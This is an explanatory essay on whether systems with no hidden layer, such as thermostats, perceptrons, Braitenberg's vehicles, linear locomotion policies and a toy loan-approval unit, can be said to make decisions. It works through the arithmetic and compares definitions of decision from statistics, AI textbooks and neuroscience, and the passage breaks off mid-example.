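# Can a system with no hidden layer make a decision? Minimal agents and the comparison with viruses

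## What is a system with no hidden layer, and why ask whether it decides?

An artificial neural network is made of simple calculating units joined by connections of differing strength. The most basic kind has no hidden layer, so the input goes straight to the units that produce the output. A household thermostat has the same structure. It measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, and one line of arithmetic describes everything it does. People who study minds, machines and living things disagree about whether such a device decides anything when it switches.

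Part of the difficulty is the word "agent", which usually means a system that people credit with acting towards goals. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on what agents might look like in a world with advanced AI, describes agency as a slippery concept that has no commonly accepted formal definition but still seems useful. One approach it describes is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which something counts as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires makes it easier to predict. Humans are the central case, but cats and countries also count.

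People are less sure about simpler systems. *61. Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* (2025), an essay on agent foundations (the study of what goal-directed minds have in common, whatever their material), lists humans and cats without qualification, then "maybe bacteria", then "maybe even thermostats" followed by three question marks. The thermostat is a useful example because we can check by hand everything it does. Anyone who proposes a test for deciding has to accept that the thermostat decides or name what it lacks.

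### The arithmetic of one unit

An input is a number that reaches the system from outside, such as a temperature reading. A weight is a number that belongs to a connection. The unit at the far end multiplies the input by it, so a large weight gives an input a lot of influence, a weight of zero gives it none, and a negative weight makes it count against. The unit adds up these products and applies an activation function, which turns the sum into the output. *Massively Parallel Systems*, a textbook chapter on networks of this sort, uses the word "neuroid" for such a unit so that nobody confuses it with a real neuron. A neuroid has no timing and fires no spikes. Its activation function may rise smoothly, in an S-shaped curve, or jump from nothing to everything at a single point. With the all-or-nothing version, the rule is:

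output 1 if w·x + b > 0, otherwise 0

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the weighted sum, found by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. The output is 1 only when the weighted sum exceeds −b, so the bias b sets the unit's threshold at −b.

A thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees has one input, the temperature x, with weight w = −1 and bias b = 20. At 17 degrees the sum is −17 + 20 = 3, which is above zero, so the output is 1 and the heating runs. At 23 degrees the sum is −3 and the heating stays off. It also stays off at exactly 20 degrees, because the sum is zero and not above it. The heating therefore runs only when the room is below 20 degrees. Turning the dial down to 18 changes only the bias, to 18. Reversing the original signs, to w = 1 and b = −20, gives the rule for an air conditioner that comes on above 20 degrees.

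The same method works with more inputs. In a house with two temperature sensors, each reading could have a weight of −½, so that the heating depends on their average. Readings of 16 and 22 then give −8 − 11 + 20 = 1, and the heating comes on even though one room is warm.

Put several of these units side by side, feed every input to each of them, and the result is a single-layer network. *Massively Parallel Systems* draws one with three inputs and four outputs, and so with twelve weights. (The chapter counts the inputs as a layer of their own and therefore speaks of a two-layer network. Other writers count only the layers that calculate. The network is the same.)

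A hidden layer is an extra row of units between input and output. Nobody outside the network sets the activity of these units or reads it off as a result. According to the chapter, they are called hidden because an observer does not, in principle, know what state they are in. In the chapter's example, three inputs feed two hidden units, and those two feed three outputs. The output units receive only the two numbers that the hidden units compute from the inputs. A hidden layer lets a network compute some things that no single-layer network can.

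### What "directly tied" can mean

People who doubt that a thermostat decides often say that its output is directly tied to its input. They may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

They may mean that no computation happens between input and output, which is the literal sense of having no hidden layer. A physical device can still have a part in between. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made from two metals bends as it warms, and the bend opens a switch that turns off the heating. But the bend only carries the temperature in another form. It doesn't combine inputs or compute anything new, so the one-line rule can leave it out without losing anything.

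Or they may mean that the system has no memory, where memory is anything inside a system that lets past input affect present output. A system whose output depends only on its current input is a reactive system. The simple thermostat is one, and so is a deep feedforward network, in which signals run from input to output through many hidden layers and never back. Once training has ended and its weights are fixed, a feedforward network that sorts photographs gives the same photograph the same label every time, whatever came before it, because its hidden layers add computation but no memory.

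Many household thermostats are the reverse case. They use two temperatures, say turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off from 21, because heating that switched at exactly 20 would keep going on and off as the room hovered around that point. At 20 degrees, what such a thermostat does depends on the room's earlier temperature as well as the current reading. The heating is off if the room has been cooling down from 22, and on if it has been warming up from 18.

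The device can behave this way with one extra connection, which feeds its last output, y, back in as a second input with a weight of 2. The bias is set to 19. When the heating was off, y is 0 and the sum is −x + 19, which is above zero only below 19 degrees. When the heating was on, y is 1 and the sum is −x + 21, which keeps the heating running until the room reaches 21 degrees. The device now stores one bit of its own past, but it still has no hidden layer because that bit is its output.

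Networks with feedback of this kind are recurrent networks. The simplest one in *Massively Parallel Systems* is likewise a single row of units whose outputs return as inputs. The chapter treats recurrent networks as the general case, since setting enough of the weights to zero turns one into a feedforward network. Hidden layers and memory therefore vary separately, and all four combinations exist:

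| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| **No hidden layer** | Simple thermostat, on below 20 degrees | Thermostat with different on and off temperatures |
| **Hidden layer** | Deep feedforward network, such as one that sorts photographs | Recurrent network with hidden units, such as one that processes a sentence word by word |

The table leaves out what is probably the most common complaint about thermostats, that they have no model of consequences. A model here is something inside a system that represents how the world works, including what an action would cause. *Discovering Agents*, a post that proposes a causal definition of agency, turns this idea into a test. Informally, it defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that gives an action for each input) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The post's example is a mouse looking for cheese,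 which will change what it does if it knows that the ice has become more slippery or that the cheese is more likely to be on the left. Something like a rock may happen to be suited to producing some outcome, but it does not adapt.

The test can be applied to the thermostat by crossing its wires so that the heating signal starts an air conditioner. At 17 degrees the output is 1, and the room gets colder. At 15 degrees the output is still 1, so the thermostat keeps cooling the room for as long as it has power. Neither w = −1 nor b = 20 represents the output's effect on the room, so changing the wiring doesn't change the rule.

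The thermostat with two switching temperatures also has no model of consequences, since its single bit records only what it last did, not what resulted. Adding hidden layers would not by itself give a network such a model if the network has only learned which outputs go with which inputs. However, a feedforward network with no memory could in principle calculate from the present input what each available action would lead to, and then output the action with the best result. Having a model of consequences is therefore separate from having hidden layers or memory. Someone who says "the output is directly tied to the input" may well mean that the system has no such model, even if they point to the missing hidden layer.

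Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence distinguishes a condition-action rule, which directly connects what a system senses to what it does, from internal state and from a model of how the world works. The textbook defines an intelligent agent as something that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve goals. It may also learn, but it does not have to. A thermostat senses and acts, so whether it is an intelligent agent under this definition depends on whether it has a goal.

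A thermostat has a goal of a sort. *what is life* (2014), a blog post that touches on the AI researcher Stan Franklin's account of agents, distinguishes explicit goals, which a system represents to itself and deliberates about, from implicit ones. An implicit goal is roughly whatever a reasonable observer would take the system to be trying to optimise. Franklin credits the thermostat with a goal, and the post reads him as meaning an implicit one. That seems right, because the thermostat's dial is set to 20 but the device does not deliberate about that number.

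### Thermostats and falling rocks

The disagreement was explicit on LessWrong, a web forum for essays on reasoning and AI. In *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, Sotala (2019) criticized the habit of treating people as agents who act on their beliefs to achieve their goals. Sotala wrote that the habit is often useful but is a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the underlying details matter. The alternative was to describe a mind as many smaller parts, which required a notion of agency that small parts could satisfy.

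Sotala took a definition of an agent from an earlier post. It says an agent has values, a model of the world, and a search process that leads to an action, but each of these can be minimal. The values can be entries in a lookup table, a stored list that gives one output for every possible input. The model can be just the current sense input, and the search can be a lookup in that table. A thermostat is then literally an agent, and the definition's author was happy with that result. In the terms used above, the thermostat's values are b = 20, its model is x, and its search checks whether a sum is above zero.

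Sotala defended this by arguing that there is no real division in nature between an agent and a process that follows rules. One can describe a thermostat as a set of rules that turns up the heating below a certain temperature, or as an agent that tries to hold a target temperature, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

One commenter granted that a thermostat has a sensor that forces a reaction, but argued that likening this to the way a person is an agent amounts to claiming that a rock runs a program called gravity when it falls. On this view, an agent translates a change into its own terms. Two neighbours who notice a fire agree that there is a fire and that they must leave, though whatever encodes "fire" probably differs a good deal between their two heads. An ant under attack also translates the attack somehow, though not consciously. The commenter held that a thermostat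 translates nothing because it is not alive and has no need to sense a starting condition against which something could count as a change.

The rock is a poor match for the thermostat because someone can change the thermostat's rule by turning its dial, without changing the laws of physics, and a rock has no dial. The comparison is a bigger problem for the definition. If bare input can count as a model and a fixed table as a search, then the rock's position could be the input and its fall the table's entry for that position. It is hard to see which clause of the definition excludes the rock.

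It is also unclear what the commenter means by translation. A bending metal strip already turns temperature into something else, so the commenter must want more than that, presumably an inner state against which the present reading counts as a change. That requires memory, and the thermostat with two switching temperatures has a little of it, while the enormous photograph-sorting network has none. If the important difference is being alive, the argument has moved from how a system works to what kind of thing it is.

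Someone else in the exchange suggested grades instead of a yes or no. Rocks in isolation are inactive, thermostats are reactive, and humans are decisive, which the proposer also labelled active, agents and conscious. A footnote to "in isolation" adds that dominoes can make up a circuit, which suggests that the grade depends on how the parts fit together and not on what they are. Grades are an improvement on arguing over one word, but the top one combines deciding with consciousness, and a system might have one without the other. The scheme also has no obvious place for the ant. Another critic later argued that a real agent must be flexible, changing its behaviour intelligently once that behaviour stopped working. The thermostat with crossed wires fails this test for the same reason it fails the one in *Discovering Agents*.

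*Thoughts On The Relationship Between Life and Intelligence* defends the appeal to life. It argues that goals can emerge in a purposeless universe only through living systems, because a system with the goal of its own survival is more likely to have successors with the same goal. "Living" here covers any self-organising system, biological or not. The essay denies that non-living machines have intrinsic goals, though it still calls them agents. A thermostat, for example, has the proximate goal of a stable temperature, but its ultimate goal is to keep humans warm.

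A virus enters a cell and uses the cell's machinery to make more viruses. It can reproduce only inside living cells, and many biologists do not count it as living. In this comparison, a system with no hidden layer is to deciding what a virus is to living. Its effects on the world are much like those of a system that decides, but it lacks the inner workings needed to count as one.

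## What can a system with no hidden layer do?

Whether a system with no hidden layer resembles a virus depends partly on how much it can do. We can prove exactly what a single threshold unit can do, because it divides its possible inputs with one straight boundary, whatever its weights.

Imagine a bathroom fan controlled by one unit with two inputs, the temperature in degrees and the humidity in per cent. The temperature has a weight of 2, the humidity has a weight of 1, and the bias is −110. At 25 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, the sum is 50 + 70 − 110 = 10, so the fan runs. At 20 degrees and 60 per cent, it is −10, so the fan stays off. On a graph with temperature along the bottom and humidity up the side, the points where the sum is zero form a straight line that slopes down to the right. The fan runs at every point above that line and nowhere else. Different weights would tilt the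 line and a different bias would shift it, but it would always be straight.

A threshold unit with no hidden layer can compute any linearly separable rule, but no others. A rule is linearly separable if some flat boundary puts all its "yes" cases on one side and all its "no" cases on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a flat sheet, and with more inputs it is the equivalent in higher dimensions. Antikythera's *Unkneading*, a book chapter on how neural networks learn, describes a cloud of points that each stand for a picture, and a sheet of paper that slides through the cloud until all the pictures of bananas lie on the far side.

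### The light on the stairs

Suppose a staircase light has two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or, and it is the standard example of something a network with no hidden layer can't compute.

The four combinations of switch positions form the corners of a square. The light is on at two diagonally opposite corners and off at the other two. Any straight line that has both "on" corners on one side also has at least one "off" corner on that side.

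The algebra is just as short. Write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, and give the switches weights w₁ and w₂. A unit that computed exclusive-or would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Both switches down, light off: b ≤ 0
- Only the first switch up, light on: w₁ + b > 0
- Only the second switch up, light on: w₂ + b > 0
- Both switches up, light off: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two "on" lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "off" lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights work. More units in the same row don't help, because each one computes its output from the same two switches and none receives another's result.

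One hidden layer with two units is enough to solve the problem. The "either" unit comes on when at least one switch is up (both weights 1, bias −0.5), and the "both" unit comes on only when both are up (both weights 1, bias −1.5). The output unit gives "either" a weight of 1 and "both" a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5. When one switch is up, the sum is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light comes on. When both are up, it is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the light goes off.

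The thresholds in the hidden units are essential here. If "either" and "both" only passed on their weighted sums, the output would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which, as Antikythera points out, is just another weighted sum. Even a network with a hundred hidden layers of that kind could do only what a single layer can.

### How much is out of reach

Exclusive-or is one of many Boolean functions that a single unit cannot compute. A Boolean function gives a yes or a no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, and a single unit can compute 14 of them. The other two are exclusive-or and its reverse, which gives a yes when the inputs match. With three inputs, the unit can compute 104 of 256 functions, about 41 per cent. With four, it can compute 1,882 of 65,536, less than 3 per cent. With ten, it can compute at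 most 2¹⁰⁰ of 2¹⁰²⁴.

These shares make the unit look weaker than it is, because most Boolean functions of ten inputs are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody will want to compute. Many useful rules are linearly separable however many inputs they have. One example is a majority vote, even if some voters count for more than others.

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, built the best-known early machine of this sort, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy, which was paying for the research, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt's mathematical claim was narrower and has held up better. The perceptron learned by correcting its mistakes. If it answered "no" when it should have answered "yes", its weights moved towards that input, and if it made the opposite mistake, they moved away.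 Rosenblatt argued that if any set of weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. No such weights exist for exclusive-or, so the procedure never stops making corrections.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what such machines could not do even with a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the final unit, like the one in Rosenblatt's machine. Each detector could see only a limited number of points. They proved that no machine of this kind can determine whether the number of black points is odd unless at least one detector sees the whole image. With two points, that task is exclusive-or. They also proved that a machine with limited detectors can't determine whether a figure is in one piece once the image is large enough.

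These results do not apply to networks that train their hidden layers. Minsky and Papert wrongly guessed that adding layers would not help.

### Several outputs at once

A thermostat chooses between two actions, but a single-layer network can choose among as many as it has output units. Usually each action has its own unit, with no threshold, and the network takes the action whose unit has the largest sum.

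A small robot has an obstacle sensor on each side and takes the action with the highest score. The score for "turn left" is the right sensor's reading, the score for "turn right" is the left sensor's reading, and the score for "go forward" is always 0.5. If the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right one reads 0.1, the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the robot turns right. If both readings are below 0.5, it goes forward. A robot with a thousand actions would need a thousand rows of weights but no hidden layer.

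The boundaries between actions are still straight. One action scores higher than another on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs for which it scores higher than all the others form a single region with flat sides and no dents. Exclusive-or is therefore still impossible if each answer has one unit. "On" would have to score highest at two opposite corners of the square, and so at the centre between them, but "off" would have to score highest at the other two corners, and so at the same centre.

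How much the lack of a hidden layer limits a system depends on what its inputs already contain. In Antikythera's banana detector, hidden layers reduce a picture to 128 numbers. Two output units, one for "banana" and one for "not banana", then each compute a value from those numbers, and the higher value determines the answer. This last step is a single-layer network. To detect apples too, one can add an apple unit to the output row and set its weights from a single picture of an apple, because the hidden layers already extract useful features from the picture.

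A row of units can do some of this preparation itself. *Massively Parallel Systems* describes a network without a hidden layer in which each output unit gives the input directly above it a weight of 1 and the two neighbouring inputs a weight of −0.5 each. If the inputs are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the four middle outputs are 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0, so they mark the edge and are zero where the brightness is uniform. Many animal sensory systems have this sort of wiring, which biologists call lateral inhibition.

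### Linear policies that walk

A harder test came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. By 2017 researchers had trained networks with hidden layers to make simulated bodies run. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the hidden layers were necessary, as many assumed, by removing them. The inputs to its linear policy were the positions and speeds of the joints and, in some tasks, information about contact with the ground. The policy multiplied these inputs by a table of weights and added a bias to calculate the torques, or turning forces, that the motors applied. During training it also added random noise to try different movements.

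They used six standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared the rewards with published results for neural networks trained with TRPO, a popular method. The scores given here for the linear policy are without its noise.

| Simulated body | Linear policy | Neural network (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 |
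| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 |

The linear policy, which has no intermediate computation, won easily on the swimmer, came within 1 per cent on the hopper and the humanoid, and fell 6 to 14 per cent short on the other three.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) also simplified the training in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their method starts with every weight at zero. It picks a small random change to all the weights, runs the simulated body once with that change and once with its opposite, and compares the two rewards. After trying a batch of these changes, it moves the weights in the directions that earned more reward, then repeats the process.

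This produced a humanoid with an average reward above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. On the swimmer, the method scored 361 after a million steps of simulation, against about 110 for PPO, another common method for training networks. It did worse than networks trained by other methods on two other tasks. On the walker it scored 894 after a million steps, against about 3,500 for PPO, and on the cheetah it scored 5,024 after ten million, less than half the score of a network trained by a method called SAC. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training from 100 random starting points, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on the walker.

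These rewards are a poor measure of walking, though. The humanoid earns 5 points for every simulation step in which it stays upright, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. This makes a score of 6,440 less impressive than it looks, for both the network and the linear policy. A score of 11,500 does require movement, but the gaits the search found included hopping on one leg, walking backwards and swirling. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concluded that these benchmarks seemed to have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk.

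Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that the simulated walker walked well if it started upright and close to its normal stride, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. When they trained policies from more varied starting positions, including lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than that of a network with hidden units.

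*Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) offers a plausible reason for this pattern. Walking is a repeated cycle, and near that cycle the correction for a small stumble is roughly proportional to the stumble, so one set of weights can supply it. Further from the cycle, the robot needs different rules for correcting itself. A deep network can fit many of these local rules, while a linear policy must use the same one everywhere.

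Later work on four-legged robots mostly supports the view that linear policies can control walking, usually with some help. In *Dynamics and Domain Randomized Gait Modulation with Bezier Curves* (2020), a separate program generated the basic stepping motion and a linear policy adjusted it, using twelve numbers that described the body's tilt and motion and the phase of each foot. The system ran in real time on cheap hardware. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (2020) used the same kind of policy for rough ground. *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023) trained robots to perform acrobatic movements. A linear policy earned the highest reward in the first stage of training and learned faster than a network with 64 hidden units, but the full system also included a network with two hidden layers.

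But the linear policies trained by imitation in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) could not compete on the ant or the humanoid within a reasonable training time. For a four-legged robot, *RANDPOL* (2025) tried a compromise much like Rosenblatt's design. It kept its hidden layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer.

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) removed the policy's input. They gave each joint a target position that rose and fell in a simple wave, with one speed for each half of the cycle. The waves did not depend on what the body was doing, so the researchers could have calculated every target in advance. A standard controller then moved each joint towards its target. On five of the simulated tasks, these waves did better than the linear policies of Mania and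 colleagues and about as well as PPO, though not as well as SAC.

They then tested both approaches on a real robot about the size of a cat. In simulation, the network trained with SAC had reached 0.81 metres per second and the waves 0.55. On the real robot, the network reached only 0.04 because its commands were too jerky, while the waves reached 0.36, the fastest walk recorded for that robot. Sensor noise could not affect the wave-driven walk, but pushes did. After this, it is hard to argue that a steady walk is evidence of much internal processing, since the legs, springs and ground contribute a good deal to producing it.

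### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg had made a similar point with imaginary machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). Vehicles 2 and 3 have a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side at the back. Two wires connect the sensors directly to the motors.

Suppose that a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 6 and the right one reads 4.

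In vehicle 2a, which Braitenberg called a coward, each wire runs to the motor on its own side, and more light makes the motor turn faster. With more light on its left, the left wheel runs at 6 and the right wheel at 4, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light gets weaker.

Vehicle 2b is the same except that its wires cross. The right sensor drives the left wheel at 4, and the left sensor drives the right wheel at 6. The vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, and both readings grow as it gets closer, so it accelerates until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg described this vehicle as aggressive.

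Vehicle 3 has motors that run by themselves, for example at a speed of 10, and light slows them down. In 3a, each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side. If the left sensor reads 6 and the right reads 4, the left wheel runs at 10 − 6 = 4 and the right wheel at 10 − 4 = 6, which turns the vehicle towards the lamp. It slows as it approaches and comes to rest facing the lamp when both sensors read 10, a behaviour Braitenberg called love.

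In 3b the wires are crossed, so the left wheel runs at 6 and the right wheel at 4. The vehicle lingers in the bright area because its motors are slow there, but it turns away from the lamp and speeds up as it leaves, perhaps towards another lamp. Braitenberg called it an explorer.

All four vehicles are single-layer networks with two inputs, two outputs and no memory. The differences in their behaviour come only from the sign of the weights and whether the wires cross. Braitenberg concluded that inventing a machine that behaves interestingly is much easier than working out from its behaviour how it is built, and that people who try to work this out tend to guess something too complicated.

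A more careful observer could learn more about vehicle 2a's wiring from one well-chosen test than from an hour of watching it avoid lamps. If the lamp is directly in front of the vehicle, both sensors give the same reading. Both wheels then turn at the same speed, and the vehicle that seemed cowardly drives straight into the lamp.

Scientists face the same problem with real animals. Psychologists have studied how disoriented animals use a room's shape and landmarks to find their way, and one established theory holds that they have a dedicated "geometric module" in the mind. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* reports that researchers have since offered two alternative explanations of some of the basic findings: a perceptron, and simple robots in the tradition of the early autonomous robots that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around 1950. If a perceptron can produce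 the same findings, those findings can't establish that animals have a geometric module, though neither alternative shows that animals lack one.

### When position does the work of memory

The vehicles have no memory, but where they end up depends on their past. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a study of a simulated running cheetah, argues that the relation between input and output at a single moment is not enough to explain such continuous movement. The output moves the body, and the body's new position changes the next input.

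In *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005) explored what this loop can do. They gave a simple simulated agent a reactive controller, which has no memory, and set it two tasks that seem to an outside observer to require an internal state.

One task was for the agent to orient itself by sight when its vision might be inverted left to right. Inversion makes an object on the left look like one on the right, so the correct turn for a given sensor reading depends on whether vision is inverted. It seems that the agent would have to find out which condition it was in and remember the answer. The other task was to tell different objects apart. Randall Beer had already studied a task of that kind in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception*, where a simulated agent caught circles and avoided diamonds, but Beer's agent had an artificial nervous system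 with internal dynamics.

The reactive agent could perform both tasks. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo explained this by considering both the controller's immediate responses and how the agent's movements unfolded over time. The agent's recent history with its surroundings affected what it did, even though the controller stored none of that history. The two researchers concluded that the behaviour of a system with a body has properties that nobody can deduce from the controller alone.

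A camera that turns steadily clockwise unless an object is in the centre of its view will find the object even if its vision is inverted. Swapping left and right leaves the centre where it was, so the camera doesn't have to detect whether its vision is inverted. The need for memory came from assuming that the agent must first work out where the object is and then turn towards it.

The body can also carry information from one moment to another. If both of vehicle 2b's motors have a constant speed of 5, plus whatever its sensors add, a brief flash from a lamp on its left makes the vehicle turn left. After the flash, it drives straight on in its new direction. Both wheels run at 5 again, as they would if the lamp had flashed on the right, and the wiring holds no record of the flash. But a minute later, an observer can still tell from the vehicle's position where the lamp was.

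The controller is still reactive, but it can lack memory while the controller and its body together have it. The 2005 result concerns reactive controllers in general, which may have hidden layers, so it is not by itself evidence about single-layer networks. The modified vehicle, however, is a single-layer network, and it uses its position in the same way.

### What one bit of memory adds

Some tasks can block this route. In a delayed-response task, an experimenter hides food under one of two identical cups while an animal or a machine watches. A screen comes down for a while, and when it rises the subject gets one choice. The cups now look the same whichever one has the food. A reactive system that stays in the same position therefore has the same input at this point on every trial, so it can be right only half the time if the food is equally often on each side. Adding hidden layers won't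 help, because the input no longer shows where the food is.

The smallest automaton that solves the task has two states, "left" and "right". When it sees food go under a cup, it enters the state for that side. Otherwise, its state stays the same. When the screen rises, it reaches to the side that matches its state.

One threshold unit can do this if, like the thermostat with two switching temperatures, it receives its own last output, y, as an extra input. Let L be 1 when food is visible on the left, let R be 1 when food is visible on the right, and let an output of 1 mean "left". The unit outputs 1 when

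2L − 2R + y − 0.5 > 0

Food on the left makes the sum at least 1.5, so the output becomes 1 whatever it was before. Food on the right makes the sum at most −1.5, so the output becomes 0. While the screen is down, L and R are both 0 and the sum is y − 0.5. This is positive if the last output was 1 and negative if it was 0, so the output stays the same throughout the delay. If the output sets the direction of an arm, and a catch holds the arm still until the screen rises, the system is right every time without a hidden layer.

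The straight boundary still limits what the unit can do with its one bit of memory. A bedside lamp with a single push button also needs only one bit, since each press switches it on if it was off and off if it was on. The lamp should be on if it was already on or if someone has just pressed the button, but not both. This is exclusive-or again, with the lamp's previous state as one of the two inputs, so it takes a hidden layer as well as memory, and a single unit that receives its last output can't do it.

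An animal may pass the delayed-response test without storing anything inside. Like the vehicle after the flash, it could turn towards the food and keep pointing that way until the screen rises. The experimenter can check for this by turning the animal round or moving it during the delay, so that its posture no longer indicates where the food is. If it still chooses correctly, and no smell or other cue remains, something inside it must have kept the information. Behaviour can be good evidence about inner workings when the experiment has ruled out simpler explanations, though this experiment would show only that the animal stored one bit of information.

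## What do statistics, neuroscience, philosophy and law call a decision?

A delayed-response test can show that an animal has remembered something. Whether the animal has also decided something depends on what "decide" means, and statistics, neuroscience, philosophy and law use the word differently. Applying each meaning to one small network is enough to compare them.

Imagine a lender that handles loan applications with a single threshold unit. The unit's three inputs are the applicant's monthly income, monthly repayments on existing debts (both in thousands of euros), and number of missed payments in the past year. The weights are 2, −3 and −1, and the bias is −2. An output of 1 releases the money, and an output of 0 sends a letter of refusal.

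One applicant earns 2,500 euros a month, repays 500 and has missed two payments. Her sum is

2 × 2.5 − 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 − 2 = 5 − 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5

The sum is below zero, so she gets a rejection letter. If she had missed one payment instead of two, the sum would have been 0.5 and she would have got the loan. The unit has no hidden layer, no memory and no model of what happens to people after they borrow money.

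### Statistics: any rule from observations to acts

The statistical usage comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he describes a decision problem as a choice among several options when the best one depends on facts that are not fully known. His example is a batch of factory goods that a buyer can accept or reject. Rejection is better if the proportion of defective items reaches a certain level, but inspecting every item would cost too much, so the buyer inspects a sample. A decision function is a rule that specifies what to do for every possible sample, such as "inspect 50 items and reject the batch if more than two are defective".

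The loan has the same structure. The lender doesn't know whether the applicant will repay, and the three inputs are the sample. *Decision function*, an encyclopedia entry by Nikulin, defines a decision function as any measurable mapping from observations to possible decisions. "Measurable" excludes only mappings too irregular for probability theory to handle. A weighted sum with a threshold is measurable, so the refusal is a decision in the statistical sense.

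Wald's definition is very easy to meet. It even allows a rule that makes no observations, so a lender who refuses everybody without opening the forms is following a decision function. So is a lender who tosses a coin, because Wald also allows rules that leave the outcome to chance. The definition concerns only which output goes with which observations, so a lookup table, a deep network and the loan unit compute the same decision function if they give the same output for every possible application.

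Wald was mainly interested in how to find a good rule, which requires someone to put a figure on each kind of mistake. Suppose the lender gains 500 euros from a loan that is repaid and loses 4,500 from one that isn't. If p is the probability of default, lending pays when 500(1 − p) is greater than 4,500p, so when p is below 10 per cent. A careful designer would then choose weights that make the sum zero where the risk of default is about 10 per cent. The designer does all this before the first application arrives, and the unit contains neither the 500 nor the 4,500.

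Wald described choosing a decision function as a problem for "the experimenter". The refusal is a decision in the sense that the rule selected it from the listed options. Statisticians can call it a decision without attributing mental states to the unit, much as they can call a number an estimate without attributing beliefs to the formula.

### AI textbooks: the simple reflex agent

Textbooks on artificial intelligence go a step further and describe the machine itself as having a decision process. Russell and Norvig's textbook, as Dubberly Design Office presents it, sorts agents into five classes:

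- A simple reflex agent applies condition-action rules to what it senses now.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of the state of the world, but it then picks its action in the same way.
- A goal-based agent works out what the world will be like if it takes a given action, and chooses one that leads to its goal.
- A utility-based agent also scores how good each outcome would be, so it can prefer one successful route to another.
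- A learning agent modifies its own program in order to do better.

The running example is a self-driving taxi. A condition-action rule is enough to make the taxi brake when the brake lights of the car in front come on, but not to choose a turn at a junction, because the correct turn depends on where the passenger wants to go.

The loan unit belongs in the bottom class, simple reflex agents. Its condition is that the sum exceeds zero, and its action is to release the money. The textbook's caption for the simple reflex agent still uses the phrase "the agent's decision process", which one might also use for the taxi that compares routes. Dubberly Design Office also maps this process onto a thermostat and places it in the comparator, which checks the reading against the set temperature. The loan unit's comparator is the check against zero.

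*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, takes an equally broad view. It counts a thermostat as an agent with embedded preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, though these are often the designer's preferences and the thermostat arguably doesn't know that they are its own. The loan unit likewise has an embedded preference for reliable borrowers. Poole and Mackworth also treat purpose as a modelling assumption, so a drug-sniffing dog may be purposive in one model and part of the environment in another.

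Their general picture of an agent fits the loan unit less well. In it, an agent has a belief state that incoming stimuli update, and it uses both this state and the stimuli to decide on its actions. The loan unit has no such state, since no application changes anything in it. But neither does a simple thermostat, which they count as an agent, so the belief state can presumably be empty.

This is a vocabulary for people who build systems to classify designs by what they can handle. Every diagram has a box labelled "decision process", whatever the box contains. By the textbooks' usage, then, a system with no hidden layer can make a decision, but that is weak evidence that a reflex agent has much in common with a person who decides.

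### Neuroscience: evidence that builds up to a bound

Neuroscientists need a stricter definition because they want to find the decision in the brain and distinguish it from the sensation before it and the movement after it. *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) defines a decision as a deliberative process that results in commitment to a categorical proposition. It compares this process to a jury taking time to weigh the evidence before settling on a verdict.

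They illustrate the process with two coins in a bag. One is fair, and the other lands heads on 60 per cent of tosses. Someone draws a coin, and the task is to say which it is after as many tosses as it takes. Each toss counts for one coin or the other by an amount that depends on how much likelier the result would be with the trick coin:

- Heads: log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.182
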